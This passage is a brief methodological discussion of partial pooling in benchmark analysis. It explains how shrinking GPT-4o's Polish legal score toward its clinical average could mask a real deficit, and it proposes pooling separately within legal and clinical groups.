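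Partial pooling reduces the false alarms that come from picking out the highest and lowest scores, but it can also hide a real weakness. It assumes that nothing except the scores distinguishes one category from another, but there was good reason to expect trouble with Polish law, and other models had much larger deficits there. Pulling GPT-4o's legal score towards its clinical average may therefore make its legal performance look too good. Researchers who expect such a difference before seeing the scores can give the legal and clinical categories separate averages and pool only within each group.
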